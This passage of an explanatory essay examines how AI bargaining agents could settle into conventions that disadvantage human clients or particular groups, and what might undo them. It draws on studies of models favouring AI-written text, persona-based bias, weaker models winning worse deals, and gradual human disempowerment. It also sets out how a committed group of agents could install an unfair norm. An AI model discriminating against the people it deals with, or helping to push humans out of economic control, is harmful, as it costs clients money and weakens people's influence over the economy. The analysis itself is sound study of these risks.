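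In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agreed with critics that the study needed more human judges. They also pointed out that the human texts were not amateur work, since sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put great effort into abstracts. They suggested that the models may show a halo effect, in which a familiar AI style makes the product itself seem better. Even if the models are reacting only to style, people who write their own descriptions still lose sales.

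Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the study's choices and found no clear sign that models favour their own writing. Models chose their own text about 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. However, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The models in this study therefore appear to have favoured AI writing over human writing, rather than the writing of their own company's models.

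Models respond differently to an explicit authorship label than to style. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), models marked human-written texts whose filenames attributed them to either a person or an AI. Some models gave lower marks to texts labelled as AI-written, while Anthropic's model on average preferred them, but the differences were small. So there is evidence that models favour AI-sounding prose, but not that they consistently give lower marks to work labelled as human-written.

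In the bargaining models' terms, writing style is a tag that people can change cheaply. Suppose a seller competing against AI-written descriptions wins 11% of contests with their own description (the rate implied by the table's 89%) and would win 50% with an AI-written one. Using AI would then bring the seller 39 more sales per 100 contests. If each sale earns $10, a $20 subscription pays for itself after about five contests. Most regular sellers would switch, leaving the disadvantage to people who rarely sell or who can't or won't use AI.

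Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax" and consider it unfair even to those who can afford it. They worry more about a speculative future in which autonomous agents do much of the trading and gradually push people out of the market. Paying for a better writing style would help people less in that future if the agents mainly dealt with one another.

### When agents carry over their clients' group

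If people bargain through agents, their social differences may carry over into the market. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, tested whether a persona changes how agents treat one another. They told an agent that it was, for example, a woman or a Black person, and paired it with an agent that had no persona. The two discussed graduate-level science questions or debated social and political claims. The researchers wrote the opening answers in advance and kept them the same across personas.

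The study measured trust by how often the other agent adopted the persona agent's view, and insistence by how often the persona agent kept its own. On average, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. Agents with personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, were less trusted and also less insistent. When both agents had personas, they yielded more readily to a partner with the same persona. These patterns persisted in groups of up to six agents.

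An agent that others trust less and that gives in more easily would probably also get worse terms in a negotiation. If so, agents might disadvantage men and White clients, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But the study measured agreement about answers and claims, not money. Its personas also told agents to act like members of a group, whereas a purchasing agent only works for a member of one.

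Other models reproduce the human pattern, which Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) measured in *To Mask or to Mirror*. They had 748 people in groups of four discuss a survival problem and elect a leader, whose score on a task determined the group's reward. Half of each group were men, and they did as well on the task as the other participants. But when names and genders were visible, the groups elected men 64% of the time, and the elected leaders scored 15% below the best person available. When participants used animal pseudonyms, the gender gap shrank and groups chose the best person more often.

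The researchers then had models repeat the elections using the participants' profiles and the transcripts of their discussions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini tended to reproduce the human choices, including the bias. Claude Haiku 3.5 often disagreed with the human groups but chose better leaders, only 2% below the best available. Agents with men's profiles were also more eager to lead, so a client's gender could affect both what an agent asks for and how others respond to it.

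Agents may disadvantage a group without knowing which clients belong to it. *Agentic Interactions* found that people's gender and personality helped explain how well the agents they had set up did in negotiations, although the agents had no access to this information. The differences were sometimes the reverse of those between human negotiators. The study also found that people differ in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want. A group with less of this ability could be at a disadvantage even if every agent treated all its partners alike.

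These differences could lead to a discriminatory norm, though they are not one yet. If agents could see which group a partner's client belonged to, and one group's agents settled for less on average, the others could learn to demand more from that whole group. LaCroix and O'Connor's simulated agents generalised this way from a single powerful member of a group.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Clients also differ in how good an agent they can afford. In Anthropic's Project Deal, sellers represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were sizeable, since the median price was $12. Clients with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

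Better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those employees' higher asking prices. Employees also did not reliably notice the disadvantage, and people can't object to a norm, or pay to escape it, if they don't know it disadvantages them. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

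How much a better model helps may depend on which side has it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but the seller's model mattered more. The average discount varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds more widely, a shop that upgrades its sales agent could gain more than its customers could win back by upgrading theirs. In Project Deal, however, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

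*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that GPT-5.2 made more balanced deals as a buyer than smaller models did, leaving more of the gain to the seller. A company that upgraded its buying agent to a stronger model might therefore pay more.

Results for people bargaining directly with a model are also mixed. In one case in *PieArena* (2026), people got an average of 39.7% of the $200,000 gain, or about $79,000. In a hiring case they got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half. Neither result shows whether people would learn to expect less over time.

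### Who adapts to whom

In the bargaining models, the side that adapts more slowly often gets more, because the other side has already learned to give way. A company that deploys an agent with a fixed policy could benefit in the same way, even if the agent is not especially good at bargaining.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent always demands $70 of every $100 gained from a deal, and the company retrains it every six months on its past deals. Five hundred freelancers each sell to it twice a month. Every freelancer soon finds that asking for half earns nothing, so they settle for $30. Demanding $70 has therefore worked in nearly all the deals used to retrain the agent, so it keeps demanding $70.

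By the thresholds described earlier, the company would do better by offering equal terms only if at least two-sevenths of the freelancers, or 143 people, kept asking for half. If they held out for six months, each would lose 12 deals worth $30 each, or $360. Equal terms would then pay them $20 more per deal, so they would recover the loss after another nine months. Each freelancer faces the same policy in every deal, but the company learns from all 500 freelancers at once, so one who held out alone would account for only 0.2% of its records.

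An agent that updates after every deal could instead be the one that gives way. If it remembers only its last five human partners and three of them demanded $70, its best reply is to ask for $30. People who keep to a standard fee, perhaps because their profession has agreed on one, would then be the side that adapts more slowly. People's habit of splitting equally might likewise lead a fast-learning agent to ask for half.

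*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) supports part of this reasoning. It models an algorithm that makes decisions about people, who adjust their behaviour in response. The side that updates less often can become the leader, which means it effectively commits to a policy and the other side makes its best reply. Following is not always worse, since in some cases both sides did better when the people led. If both sides try to lead, each may update as slowly as it can, and they might never interact.

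An agent that holds to a fixed demand also helps its client only if the demand is a good one. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models bargained over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, the typical price was $225,000, so the buyer got the whole $10,000 gain. A person who used it to sell a house would have been stuck with an agent that gave way. The example shows that slow adaptation can lock in a bad bargain as easily as a good one, although these models were well behind the best available even then.

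### Who can walk away

Bargaining also depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side gets if there is no deal. Suppose a person gets *d* without a deal, and their partners demand either 50 or 70 of every 100. The person does better on average by asking for 30 than by asking for 50 once the share of partners demanding 70 exceeds 20/(50 − *d*).

| Fallback | Share of partners demanding 70 above which it pays to settle for 30 |
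|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 or more | Never |

A company whose agent negotiates with hundreds of suppliers at once loses little if one walks away, while a freelancer with rent due may have no other buyer that week. The freelancer then gives in sooner, which makes a norm that disadvantages humans more likely even if nobody treats "human" as a mark of lower status.

People can also have the advantage over agents. An agent that must buy a part by midnight has a weak fallback if only one person has the part in stock. People can also use agents to find alternatives and so improve their own fallback. For example, when a company and a person divide a gain of 100 under Nash's formula, the company gets 65 if it can fall back on 40 and the person can fall back on 10. If the person's agent finds another buyer who raises the person's fallback to 40, each side gets 50. But if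 buyers' agents prefer AI-written offers, people who write their own may receive fewer alternatives and so have a weaker fallback.

In PieArena, people got 39.7% of what the two sides gained beyond their fallbacks, whereas Nash's formula would have given them half. Differences in fallback do not explain the gap, because the study counted only gains beyond them, so something else about the negotiation favoured the model.

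Agents may also fail to use their bargaining power. Shah and colleagues gave one side of the house sale better alternatives and more time. When the models also had details of the house and comparable properties, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, the best price for the seller, whichever side had the advantage. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. The price depended more on the model than on which side had the advantage, so the bargaining theory is a poor guide to agents like these. It should be a better guide to agents whose owners train them to maximize profit, since those would learn when holding out earns more.

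### Losing leverage across the economy

Disagreement points also matter outside individual deals. If a worker and an employer can produce 100 together and neither has an alternative, each gets 50 under Nash's formula. If the employer can produce 60 by using AI instead, the worker's share falls to 20. At 90, it falls to 5, and above 100 the employer has no reason to hire the worker. The worker's loss doesn't depend on a tag or a convention, so changing what people and agents expect of each other would not prevent it.

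*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of concern to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and the cooperation of soldiers and officials. When the paper was written, pay for labour had made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounted for about 70%. If AI replaces most human work, people lose their wages, their ability to threaten strikes and much of their influence as customers.

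Humans can become locked into disadvantaged roles even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that hands them over to faster, cheaper AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

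One objection is that agents work for people, so when a purchasing agent gets $70 and a freelancer gets $30, the $70 goes to the company's owners. On this view, the losing group is people who own little and have weak agents or none, rather than humans as a whole. The objection weakens any claim that agents are already taking income from humanity as a whole. In Project Deal, every dollar an Opus agent gained went to one employee at another's expense.

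Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through investments or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which many cannot afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the relative case, ownership could protect people's incomes, but it would protect their control less well if AI systems made too many decisions, too quickly, for owners to supervise. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, in which case no human owner would receive the gains.

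Another objection is that new technology has usually created new work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work. Their argument depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in most jobs. If even a few essential tasks still required people, those who could do them would still be able to bargain by withholding their labor.

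*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The two could conflict, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, protest and refuse to buy, and companies that replace their workers may lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that competition and the links between institutions would make resistance hard to coordinate. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics that the bargaining models can't settle. The models do suggest that a threat to withhold work is most effective while employers still have no good alternative.

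## What dissolves an unequal convention

Under a discriminatory norm, each group's demand is the best reply to the other's, so no agent gains by changing its demand alone. A remedy has to make the groups harder to tell apart, change what agents expect, or change what each demand earns. A remedy that works against favouritism or learned bias may have no effect on a discriminatory norm, and can even make the losing group worse off.

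### Hiding or blurring tags

The simplest remedy is a few lines in the prompt telling agents to ignore group identity. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truth or Tribe* on agents that answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent had a persona and saw answers from two other agents, one with a persona more similar to its own than the other's. When both answers were wrong, agents tended to follow the more similar agent. On one set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's preference for that agent was about 4 percentage points when the two personas were almost equally similar to its own, and 21 points when one nearly matched its own and the other was unrelated.

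The researchers tried three prompts against this favouritism:

- An identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge answers only by whether they were correct, and not to let a shared background influence it.
- A structured argument made the agent list reasons why each answer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and only then decide.
- A panel of imaginary advisers made the agent write out what a logician and a sceptic would say before it decided.

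All three prompts reduced the favouritism, and the simplest, the identity-blind instruction, reduced it most. The evidence is narrow, because Lei and colleagues tested the prompts only on GPT-4o and one set of questions. Those questions also had correct answers, unlike a division of money, so the model had something other than identity to go by.

In bargaining, an instruction to ignore identity tags could hurt the agents it is meant to protect. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the 70/30 norm is in place and one Orange agent starts ignoring tags, so it must make the same demand of everyone. Asking for half earns 50 from Orange partners and nothing from Blue ones, or 25 on average, so it does better to ask everyone for 30. Its average still falls from 40 to 30. A Blue agent that ignores tags does best to ask everyone for half, and its average falls from 60 to 50. The instruction reduces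 discrimination if Blue agents follow it, but their owners have a reason not to use it.

The result is better if the marketplace removes the tag from every message. Each agent then has to combine its two lists. A Blue agent remembers Orange partners who asked for 30 and Blue partners who asked for 50, so it does best to ask for half. An Orange agent remembers as many 70s as 50s and at first asks for 30. But no one demands 70 any more, so the old 70s drop off its list and it soon asks for half too. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues give human examples of this approach, such as anonymous orchestra auditions and job applications with the names hidden. They point out that such measures don't make individuals responsible for fixing the problem.

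Hiding group labels fails when agents can infer the group from something else. Chen's agents still favoured their own group without labels as long as they recognised the participants' names. Lei and colleagues used no group labels, and their agents inferred who was similar from one-sentence descriptions. Removing the descriptions brought the favouritism close to zero. A marketplace would therefore have to hide account names and any wording that differs between platforms, which would also stop honest agents from building a reputation.

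Unreliable tags also weaken a norm, especially when the stronger group's tags are unreliable. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues found this in simulations where the stronger group had a fallback of 30 out of 100 and agents could demand 40, 50 or 60. Each agent showed the wrong tag with a fixed probability. The ranges in the table come from two mirror-image versions of each setting, each run 100 times.

| Tags that are sometimes wrong | Equal division | Stronger group gets more |
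|---|---|---|
| None | 19–26% | 72–78% |
| Weaker group's, a quarter of the time | 38–43% | 56–58% |
| Weaker group's, half the time | 46–52% | 46–51% |
| Stronger group's, a quarter of the time | 84–88% | 10–13% |
| Stronger group's, half the time | 92–99% | 0–3% |

The simulations began with random demands, so they are better evidence about preventing a norm than about ending one.

### Letting tags change

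Popa-Wyatt and colleagues' main model lets agents change their tags themselves. It has 50 blue agents and 50 red ones, and the blue agents may have a better fallback. An agent's strategy has three parts: the tag it shows, its demand when it sees tag A and its demand when it sees tag B. At the start, everyone in a group shows the same tag and demands are random. Each round then has three steps:

1. Each agent has a 2% chance of copying the tag of a randomly chosen agent from either group.
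2. Every agent bargains with every other agent.
3. Agents pair up within their own group. The one that earned less may copy the other's whole strategy, with a probability equal to the difference in their earnings divided by the largest difference possible.

Suppose the population is drifting toward a rule that gives more to agents showing tag A. A red agent that shows tag A and makes the matching demands earns more than other red agents, so the others copy it. As tag A spreads among the reds, partners can no longer use it to tell who is red and should get less. This is why equal division was more common than with fixed tags. Raising the chance of copying a tag to 10% gave similar results.

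Inequality can persist in the model in two ways, both because agents copy tags from anyone but demands only from their own group. In some runs, everyone ended up with the same tag, but blue agents asked for 50 and red agents still asked for 40. The red agents would have gained by asking for 50, but no red agent still did so for the others to copy. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues note that occasional random demands would remove this outcome. In other runs with a shared tag, blue agents demanded 60 and red agents 40. That outcome is stable when the blue agents' fallback is good enough, so ending it also requires a change in power.

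Changing tags raises harder questions for people than for software. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues discuss proposals to abolish gender or racial categories. Abolition could harm people who value those identities and make past injustice harder to correct, since a society that no longer recognises a group cannot compensate it. In their models, a tag can stop supporting an unequal norm without disappearing, which suggests a compromise. If enough people dress, speak or work in ways that don't fit the usual markers, the markers reveal less about who belongs to which group, while the identities survive. The researchers do not think anyone has a duty to do this, and they accept that the most oppressed groups often lack the freedom to.

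### Holding out together

A group that cannot hide or change its tag can still change what the other group expects. A lone Orange agent that asks for half makes up too little of any Blue agent's memory to change what Blue agents demand, but the effect grows much faster than the number of Orange agents asking for half. Suppose agents remember 20 partners from the other group and never make random demands. A Blue agent then switches to half once six of its 20 Orange partners have asked for half. Another Orange agent switches to half once 13 of its 20 Blue partners have asked for half.

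| Orange agents who hold out | Blue agents who switch to half | Other Orange agents who then join |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Almost none |
| 20% | 20% | Almost none |
| 30% | 58% | 36% |
| 40% | 87% | Nearly all |

If 20% hold out, the effort stalls, and those agents keep losing 30 in most of their deals with Blue agents. If 30% hold out, enough others join that the rest of the population moves to equal division. Organisers therefore need a way to recruit enough agents before anyone starts. Otherwise the first agents to hold out take these losses and achieve nothing. Rival companies that arrange this together may break competition law.

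Experiments with people have found a similar threshold. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added participants who always used a different one.

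In the five groups where these committed participants made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the others used the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

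Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. In their model, people choose the name that would have worked best with their recent partners, and shorter memories lower the threshold. Even with memories of more than 100 interactions, the threshold stayed well below half the population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

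The share of dissenting agents needed to overturn a convention varies far more for language-model agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with the same one of two letters, then added agents that always played the other. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Overturning a letter the population would rarely have chosen took a smaller share than overturning one it favoured.

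In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this asymmetry for sets of interchangeable words. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63% of the agents. If "Blue gets more" and "Orange gets more" differ like this for some model, a few agents could overturn one of these norms, but overturning the other might take most of the population.

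The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns measured in four models. On a network where a few agents had many more links than the rest, the median threshold was 16% when committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they had the most links, and 35% when they had the fewest. An Orange agent that deals with hundreds of Blue agents would likewise appear in many more of their records than one that deals with three.

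None of these percentages applies directly to bargaining, because Blue agents lose 20 per deal when an unequal norm ends, while nobody loses when a group changes its name for a face. The experiments still show that both people and language-model agents give up an established convention when enough of their partners ignore it.

The same method can install an unfair norm. Suppose everyone asks for half and a committed group of Blue agents starts demanding 70 from Orange agents. By the arithmetic used in the table, the attempt stalls if 40% of Blue agents take part. If half do, about 75% of Orange agents give way, and about 60% of the remaining Blue agents then find it worthwhile to demand 70 too. Installing the unequal norm takes a larger share than ending it, but one company might run half of all Blue agents, while Orange agents might belong to hundreds of small firms. The naming experiments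 suggest that the share could be much smaller with language models.

Moving in steps can reduce the number of agents needed to change an unequal convention. If agents can also demand 40 or 60, Orange agents can first ask for 40. A Blue agent then does better to demand 60 than 70 once more than one in seven of its partners ask for 40. After that, it does better to demand 50 once more than one in six of its partners ask for 50. Moving straight from 70 to 50 requires more than two in seven to ask for 50. Flint and colleagues found similar shortcuts among words and suggest that such shortcuts could help move a population away from a harmful convention. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes they tested reduced the total effort, and the intermediate convention can become entrenched. In bargaining, the population might stop at 60/40, which is almost as stable as equality by the mistake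 count.

Ending a campaign too early carries a similar risk. When Flint and colleagues let agents choose among three words and withdrew the committed agents before the change was complete, a word that nobody had promoted took over in 3% to 13% of cases.

### Changing what demands earn

Rules can remove the unequal norm without any agent having to hold out. If the marketplace rejects demands for 70, this is what remains of the payoff table:

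| | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 50 | **50, 50** | 50, 30 |
| Agent demands 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Asking for half now earns 50 whatever the partner does, and asking for 30 earns 30. Each agent therefore does best to ask for half even if it still expects the other group to be aggressive. The unequal equilibrium no longer exists, so chance cannot bring it back.

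A minimum share works the same way. If no agent may accept less than 40, a demand for 70 can never succeed. But both rules remove only the inequality they cover. If demands of 60 and 40 are still allowed, agents can settle on a milder discriminatory norm.

Such a rule is also hard to enforce, because the marketplace has data on prices but not on gains. A price of $170 gives the seller 70% of the gain if the seller would have accepted $100 and the buyer would have paid $200. If the buyer would have paid $240, the same price is an even split. Agents could also move the inequality into terms the rule doesn't cover, such as late payment or extra work. Some unequal splits are also fair, because one side contributed more.

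If agents in the disadvantaged group are guaranteed a larger payment when a deal fails, they lose less by holding out. An Orange agent guaranteed more than 30 has no reason to accept 30. However, whoever guarantees the payment has to cover it each time a deal fails, and the guarantee gives agents less reason to reach agreement.

The share of Orange agents who must hold out for half depends on what Blue agents get when a deal fails. If a Blue agent gets *d* from a failed deal, asking for half becomes its better demand once more than 20/(70 − *d*) of its Orange partners do the same. That threshold is 29% when *d* is 0 and 50% when *d* is 30, so reducing the Blue group's fallback advantage would make the norm easier to overturn.

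However, equal fallbacks are not enough to end a norm. Someone also has to change what the agents expect. If an advantage for Blue agents produced the 70/30 norm and both sides' fallbacks then drop to zero, 70 and 30 are still the best replies to each other.

### Rewriting agents' records

With software, designers can change expectations directly by editing agents' memories, as the naming-game experimenters and Chen did.

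In the bargaining model, rewriting one group's records is enough to end an unequal convention, provided the change reaches every member at once. If all Orange agents remember 20 Blue partners who asked for half, they keep asking for half for at least eight deals, which is long enough because Blue agents switch after six. If the gain is $100 per deal, each Orange agent loses about $180 before Blue agents switch. If designers instead rewrite the Blue agents' records, Blue agents ask for half for at least 14 deals, and Orange agents switch after 13. No deals fail in this case, and the Blue agents' owners bear the cost.

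A company that edits only its own Orange agent gets a worse result. The agent asks for half until it has met eight or nine Blue partners who demand 70. It loses about $250, and the norm doesn't change. Deleting every agent's memory is also unreliable, because the population starts over and might reach another unequal norm.

A convention written into agents' records can also fail without any opposition, as it did in the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned an established letter. Passaro and colleagues saw the same in 15 of their settings, all with Llama. If a model tends to favour Blue when it sees mixed records, a convention of equal splits may not last. Designers can check this before launching a market by giving the agents records of equal splits, letting them trade and repeating the test with the platform names swapped.

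### Auditing who receives what

Designers need to record who receives what to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. In Lee's simulations, counting actions alone did not reveal the bias, and averages in a bargaining market can hide even more. The table shows the average share an agent gets from each kind of partner when the groups are equal in size. In the last row, a tenth of deals between the groups fail because both sides favour their own group.

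| State of the market | Blue from Blue | Blue from Orange | Orange from Blue | Orange from Orange | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Discriminatory norm | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal favouritism on both sides | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |

An audit of the overall average would miss the discriminatory norm and make the market with mild favouritism look worse. Auditors who also record both parties' groups can tell the three apart, but they need further runs with the names swapped to determine whether a norm or a learned bias caused the second pattern.

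Small biases take a lot of data to detect. An auditor would need roughly 400 decisions toward each group to find a gap like the five-point one in how often Lee's Llama agents complimented each group. Records of completed deals also leave out agents that stopped dealing with the other group because the terms were poor.

Auditing can conflict with hiding tags, because the auditor has to know which group each agent or client belongs to. The marketplace could share that information only with the auditor, but for human clients this means storing sensitive personal data. The audit changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, for example by issuing the kind of public reprimand that Chen tested.

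### Why O'Connor expects inequality to return

O'Connor uses the bargaining models to argue that minor reforms such as moral education or anti-bias training may do little by themselves. An unequal norm is an equilibrium, so people follow it because they would do worse by departing from it alone. O'Connor draws on the philosophers Okin and Cudd, who argue that oppressed women often cooperate with their oppression because doing so is rational. Training may change what people think of the norm without reducing what they lose by defying it. Many people have to act differently at once to change the norm, which O'Connor thinks may explain why social change so often involves protest and resistance. Places where members of a disadvantaged group can meet and coordinate would help.

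O'Connor adds that reforms are unlikely to last if they leave differences in power intact, and expects reparations to do more than implicit-bias training. Even then, the few conditions that unequal norms need would remain, so O'Connor thinks inequity will keep coming back and a society has to keep defending fairness.

The argument about training is convincing for conventions but does not apply to every kind of bias. If agents treat a group badly because of something a model learned from its data, or because they favour their own side, an instruction can change their behaviour directly, as Lei and colleagues found. The argument also depends on the assumption that training changes attitudes and not actions, but retraining a software agent can change what it demands.

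A designer who controls every agent could avoid the coordination problem that O'Connor describes by updating all Blue and Orange agents at once to ask for half. Afterwards, no agent would gain by asking for anything else. But few markets have such a designer. If hundreds of companies own the agents, each Blue owner would give up about 10 per deal on average under the change, and a company that updated only its own agents would lose money while its competitors kept demanding 70. A firm that supplies the model behind most of the agents comes closer to controlling them all, but its customers can still prompt their agents to demand more.

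The claim that inequality keeps returning is more plausible for small pools of agents with short records, and for groups that differ in power or size, than for a large market of equal groups. Once such a market reached equal division, it would probably stay there.

Designers can also remove conditions that no human society could. They can keep tags out of the prompt, or stop agents from learning and have them always ask for half. If an agent always asks for half, its partners gain nothing by demanding more, but an even split would be wrong for deals where one side contributes more, and the agent loses every deal with a partner that insists on 70. Replacing the model could also undo an unequal convention, since different models have very different tipping points. Flint and colleagues warn that changing the model could create new weaknesses in a population, so designers would need to repeat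 their tests after each upgrade.

Operators can update their agents in this way, though not the people who deal with them. The company whose purchasing agent takes $70 of every $100 in its deals with 500 freelancers could have the agent ask for half instead, and no freelancer would need to hold out for better terms. The freelancers would gain as soon as they noticed and raised their own demands. The company would give up $20 per deal, so it has little reason to do this unless a law, a strike or better offers from other buyers make the old terms more expensive.
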